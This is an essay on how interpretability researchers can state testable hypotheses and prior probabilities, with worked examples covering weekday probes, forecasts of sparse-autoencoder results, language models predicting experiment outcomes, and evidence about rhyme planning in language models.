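The researcher's first draft used only dates from 2000 to 2019. When she tried to fill in the probabilities, she noticed that she expected a high score whether the model calculated weekdays or recalled them, because news articles from those years often print the weekday beside the date. So she added dates from 2100 to 2119, which texts rarely mention and which only a model that calculates weekdays should handle. Each period has its own probe, fitted to 5,000 dates and tested on 1,000 others, so a low score on the later dates can't come from using a probe fitted to the earlier ones.

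She counts a score above 40% as high and one below 25% as low, and gives each result a probability under each account.

| Result | Calculation | Recall | Training adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| both scores low | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| recent high, remote low | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| both scores high | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| anything else | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

She assigns a probability of 0.6 to calculation, 0.3 to recall and 0.1 to training having no effect. Before the experiment, she works out how each row would change these probabilities. Two high scores would raise calculation to 0.96. A high score on recent dates and a low one on remote dates would lower it to 0.25, so she records this as the result that would change her mind.

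The probe scores 71% on recent dates and 17% on remote ones, while the random copies score between 13 and 16% on both. Calculated as for the animal probe, her overall probability for this result was 0.241, a surprisal of 2.1 bits. Her probability that the model calculates the answer falls to 0.25, and her probability that it recalls the answer rises to 0.75. Without the remote dates, she might have reported the 71%, five times the chance rate, as evidence that the model had learned how the calendar works.

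Calculation still has a probability of 0.25, partly because the model might work out weekdays in a later layer, or only when a question requires it. A critic who thinks this is more likely could raise the entry for calculation in the second row from 0.10 to 0.30. The likelihood ratio in favour of recall would then fall from 6 to 2, and both sides would know exactly which number they disagree about.

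So far she knows only that the weekday is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, she planned an intervention on prompts such as "The day after 14 March 2014 was a". Moving the activation from the average for Fridays to the average for Sundays should change the answer from Saturday to Monday. Before running the experiment, she put the probability that at least half the answers would change this way at 0.8 if the model uses the weekday and 0.05 if it does not. When she ran it, 64% of answers changed, compared with 2% for random pushes of the same size. The likelihood ratio of 16 raises her probability that the model uses the weekday from 0.5 to 0.94.

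She concludes that the model almost certainly uses stored weekdays for recent dates and probably can't calculate weekdays in general. She had expected it to calculate them.

### Making a hypothesis testable

Much of this advice is older than the cases above. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on intuition and appealing pictures. They advised researchers to "question their 'wow'", meaning to be most sceptical of whatever feels most intuitive.

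Some neurons respond to a particular feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions can't be tested, because nobody can say what result would contradict it. A slightly better claim is that if these neurons matter, researchers will find some. That could turn out false, but finding them would prove little, because some would exist by chance and others might not affect what the network does.

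The next version predicts that switching off these neurons will lower the network's accuracy. Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version predicts that switching off curve neurons will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that networks rely more on patterns spread across many neurons. If so, removing a pattern that represents curves should lower accuracy more than switching off single neurons.

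One group found a neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Another group switched it off and found that the network could still recognise sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos later trained networks while discouraging neurons from specialising in particular classes of image, and the networks performed about as well, and sometimes better. The existence of selective neurons was therefore weak evidence for how the networks worked.

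Even the strongest version would benefit from numbers. A neuron is one of many directions in a network's activations, so a search through all of them will nearly always find a direction more selective than any neuron. Removing that direction would probably do more damage than removing a neuron under both hypotheses, so the researchers would need to say how much more damage they would expect under each.

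*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) revisits Leavitt and Morcos's standard and finds that work based on interventions comes closer to meeting it. But it argues that such work still lacks clear criteria for success or failure.

### Ten dated probabilities

In May 2024 the researcher Stephen Casper published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The prediction market page *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on Manifold, quotes the full list. Casper gave 99% to experiments in which people judge whether features look interpretable, 95% to changing the model's behaviour with hand-picked features, and 80% to a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task. He gave the other seven between 5% and 25%. Most of those would have required autoencoders to compete with other methods, for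 example at removing a harmful behaviour.

The paper appeared later that month. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, judged that it had done the first three things and none of the other seven. Casper then scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each thing it did and subtracting p for each thing it didn't. This equals the number of things done minus the sum of the probabilities:

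3 − 3.74 = −0.74

The score hardly supports Casper's conclusion that the paper had underperformed expectations. If the ten outcomes were independent, the number of things the paper did would typically differ from the expected number by about 1, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary. Casper's probabilities implied a 33% chance that none of the seven less likely things would happen. They were excellent forecasts, with an average Brier score of 0.02. Casper's main complaint, that Anthropic had not shown autoencoders to be competitive with other methods, may be fair, but it does not depend on the score.

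The forecasts also combined two questions, whether Anthropic would try something and whether it would work. One item was a form of training that Casper thought Anthropic was interested in but not working on. Its absence from the paper is almost no evidence about whether it works. It would have been more useful to give one probability that Anthropic would try each item and another that the item would work if tried.

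A forecast about "the next paper" also depends on how much a team decides to put into one publication. The Manifold market avoided this with a deadline. Traders bet on whether at least eight of the ten things would happen by 26 May 2025 for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to no. The market's creator presumed the answer was no and gave others a few days to argue otherwise, so nobody seems to have checked the items one by one.

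### How well anyone can predict an experiment

A result that contradicts experts is more impressive if experts usually predict such results correctly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts do, using pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training. Forecasters had to say which idea had done better on a set of benchmarks. The team recruited 25 language-processing researchers, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs.

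The majority vote of the five experts was correct for 48.9% of the pairs, about as often as a coin flip would be. Five people flipping coins would each agree with their group's majority 69% of the time, on average. The experts agreed with theirs 75.1% of the time, which is at most weak evidence that they shared some knowledge.

Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. It chose correctly for 29 of 45 pairs (64.4%), compared with 22 for the experts. With so few pairs, the size of its advantage is very uncertain. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, it chose correctly for 77%.

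Wen and colleagues report that models without this training were no better than random guessing, with GPT-4.1 scoring about 52%. But each model saw every pair in both orders and was scored correct only if it picked the right idea both times. Independent guesses would have scored 25%, so these models may have performed better than the comparison with random guessing implies. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that similar training raised a much smaller model's accuracy from 20.13% to 77.1%. A coin flip between two ideas is right 50% of the time, so the first figure probably reflects the scoring or the answer format more than the model's judgement.

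Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked for numbers instead of a choice. They had language models propose changes to machine-learning programs, ran the changes and kept 269 results. Five models predicted the score after each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time, with an R-squared of 0.49. This is a squared correlation, so it does not penalise a model for getting the overall scale of the score changes wrong.

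Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models systematically underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus had predicted a change of about 1.2. This may not be a fault, because a forecaster who knows only some of what determines a result should make predictions that vary less than the results do.

A fairer check starts from the prediction and asks how large the change turned out to be. The slope for this comparison is the R-squared divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report:

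0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Opus predicted a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, so its predictions were slightly too large. The other four models overestimated by more, with slopes between 0.62 and 0.72.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses this kind of prediction to choose which experiments to run. Such predictions could also help researchers check claims that a finding is surprising. If a model's training data ends before a result became public, researchers can ask it what it expects years later, without hindsight bias, though they would have to word the question so that it doesn't reveal the answer. These studies compared methods by their benchmark scores, so they don't show how well a model would predict an interpretability finding, such as a network representing the months in a circle.

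### Looking without a hypothesis

Some interpretability researchers think that testing one hypothesis against another suits older sciences better than theirs. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), point out that such a test works when the truth is probably among the hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who listed explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. They argue that researchers in a young field first have to find out which hypotheses to consider, and that single numbers rarely help with that. In one of their projects on training autoencoders, the summary scores looked promising until they examined individual features and found the scores misleading.

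"Reflections on Qualitative Research" suggests looking for what it calls the signal of structure, a pattern so complex that it can't be noise or a product of the measurement. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, he needed no hypothesis about cells to know he was seeing something real. The paper adds that such a finding holds up even if the researcher looked at hundreds of other things and reported only this one.

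Likelihood ratios support this argument. Suppose noise or a flaw in the lens would produce a picture like Hooke's once in 10¹² attempts. After a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing one is still about one in 10⁹. Searching widely does little to weaken the evidence from a pattern this improbable under every mundane explanation, but it greatly weakens the evidence from a probe score only slightly better than the baseline.

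It is hard to know every dull explanation. Olah and Jermyn cite saliency maps, whose detail may come from the photograph rather than the network. The circle of months was far too orderly to be noise, but word co-occurrence was enough to explain it. A striking pattern can therefore need explaining without showing what the network does with it.

Exploratory researchers may have no idea what they will find, but they can still write down what their method would show if the network had learned nothing interesting. They could run the method on a network with random weights, on static embeddings or on the raw input before looking at the trained network.

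### The planned rhyme

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's language models, completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead" and found that it did. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it would write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line, so they expected to find two parallel paths at the last word, one for rhyme and one for meaning.

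*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. The team used a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates the computations in a network's layers with features that researchers can try to label. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

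When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". Intervening at other positions in the couplet did not affect the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The words before the ending also changed, so the model was choosing them to lead to that ending.

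This is good evidence, because a model that chose its rhyme only at the last word should not have responded to changes at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues also labelled the features before measuring the effects of the interventions. They report planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They found their method satisfying on about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, which included many tasks besides poetry.

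The defence of exploration doesn't always fit this finding well. Unlike the physicist who had never heard of nuclear physics, the team had two hypotheses, improvisation and planning, and a clear idea of which to expect. They could have written this down beforehand in a few sentences. If they were 90% sure of improvisation, finding planning carried 3.3 bits of surprise, but if they were 60% sure, it carried only 1.3. Readers can't tell how sure the team was, because it described its expectation after it had the result.

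An earlier record could also have defined success. One published example of a successful intervention with "rabbit" is a line that ends in "hare". The ending is sensible, but it does not match the description of the test, and readers don't know how many of the 70% are like it.

A definition of planning would have helped even more, because later studies of open models seem to contradict each other. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani and Watts, 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvises on the same poem task. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models and calls implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present even in models with a billion weights.

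Maar and colleagues changed the activation either at the line break or at the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. Changing the last word would probably change the rhyme even in a model that improvises, because it has to look back at that word to find a rhyme. In a more informative test, they removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the second line must have been leading towards it.

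Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the rhyme information that can be decoded at the line break. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activation there with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly responded, and relied on the last word of the first line instead. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40 to 90%.

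In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights. They found that the models often identify a rhyme in advance, but that even large ones "seldom plan far ahead".

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) divided Anthropic's finding into three claims and tested them on models with at most 2.6 billion weights. The claims were that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the line break, and that features for the planned word are active there. Only the first held up. The intervention worked only next to the rhyming word, where adding a feature can affect the output directly. At the line break, the added word usually just became the first word of the new line, as in 703 of 720 samples from one experiment.

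Jacopin then replaced the whole activation at the line break, without using a transcoder. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin interprets the results as limiting where Anthropic's finding applies, not as refuting it. That seems right, because the models tested are far smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku and the transcoders much less detailed. If the Anthropic team had listed such claims beforehand and estimated the share of models in which each would hold, later researchers could have checked those estimates too.

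### Unlisted hypotheses and other objections

The form for the weekday study has no column for a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. Researchers can partly fix this by reserving some probability for "something else". Suppose the researcher had reserved 5%, and the probe then scored 15% on recent dates and 80% on remote ones. If she assigns this result a probability of 0.001 under each listed hypothesis and 0.05 under "something else", the probability that the list is incomplete rises from 5% to 72%. The 0.05 she assigned to the result is arbitrary, since no one can say what an unknown hypothesis predicts. But a result that is very improbable under every listed hypothesis is a good reason to go back to exploring, and without the list she might not have noticed how odd it was.

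A written expectation can also narrow what researchers notice. If a program calculates only the scores in the plan, nobody may look at the cases where the model did something else. For a while, the maze team dismissed such cases as exceptions. Their expectations would have influenced them even without a written plan, but a plan can make the problem worse by giving people a reason to stop once they have the planned score. After the planned analysis, researchers could read individual cases, preferably with someone who hasn't seen the expectations, and report what they find as exploratory.

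How surprising a finding is also depends on whose expectation researchers record. Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence of planning in language models, so a specialist who knew that work should have been less surprised by the rhymes than the team was. There is no correct amount of surprise to report, but researchers can say whose probabilities they are using and ask people who favour different hypotheses for theirs. Asking someone who doubts the finding is especially useful, because a team may attribute predictions to the rival hypothesis that its supporters would reject.

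Finally, how surprising a result is doesn't determine how much it matters. Casper had given a probability of at least 80% to everything that Anthropic's autoencoder paper went on to do. A commenter replied that it was still important to know whether the method worked on larger models, and that people could have argued beforehand that it would work either better or worse on them. Casper had also given a 25% probability to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour in a way that could compete with simply screening the training data. Success would have carried only 2 bits of surprise, but it would have given engineers a practical reason to use autoencoders. Researchers who want to claim that a result is important should therefore write down separately what someone would do differently depending on the result.
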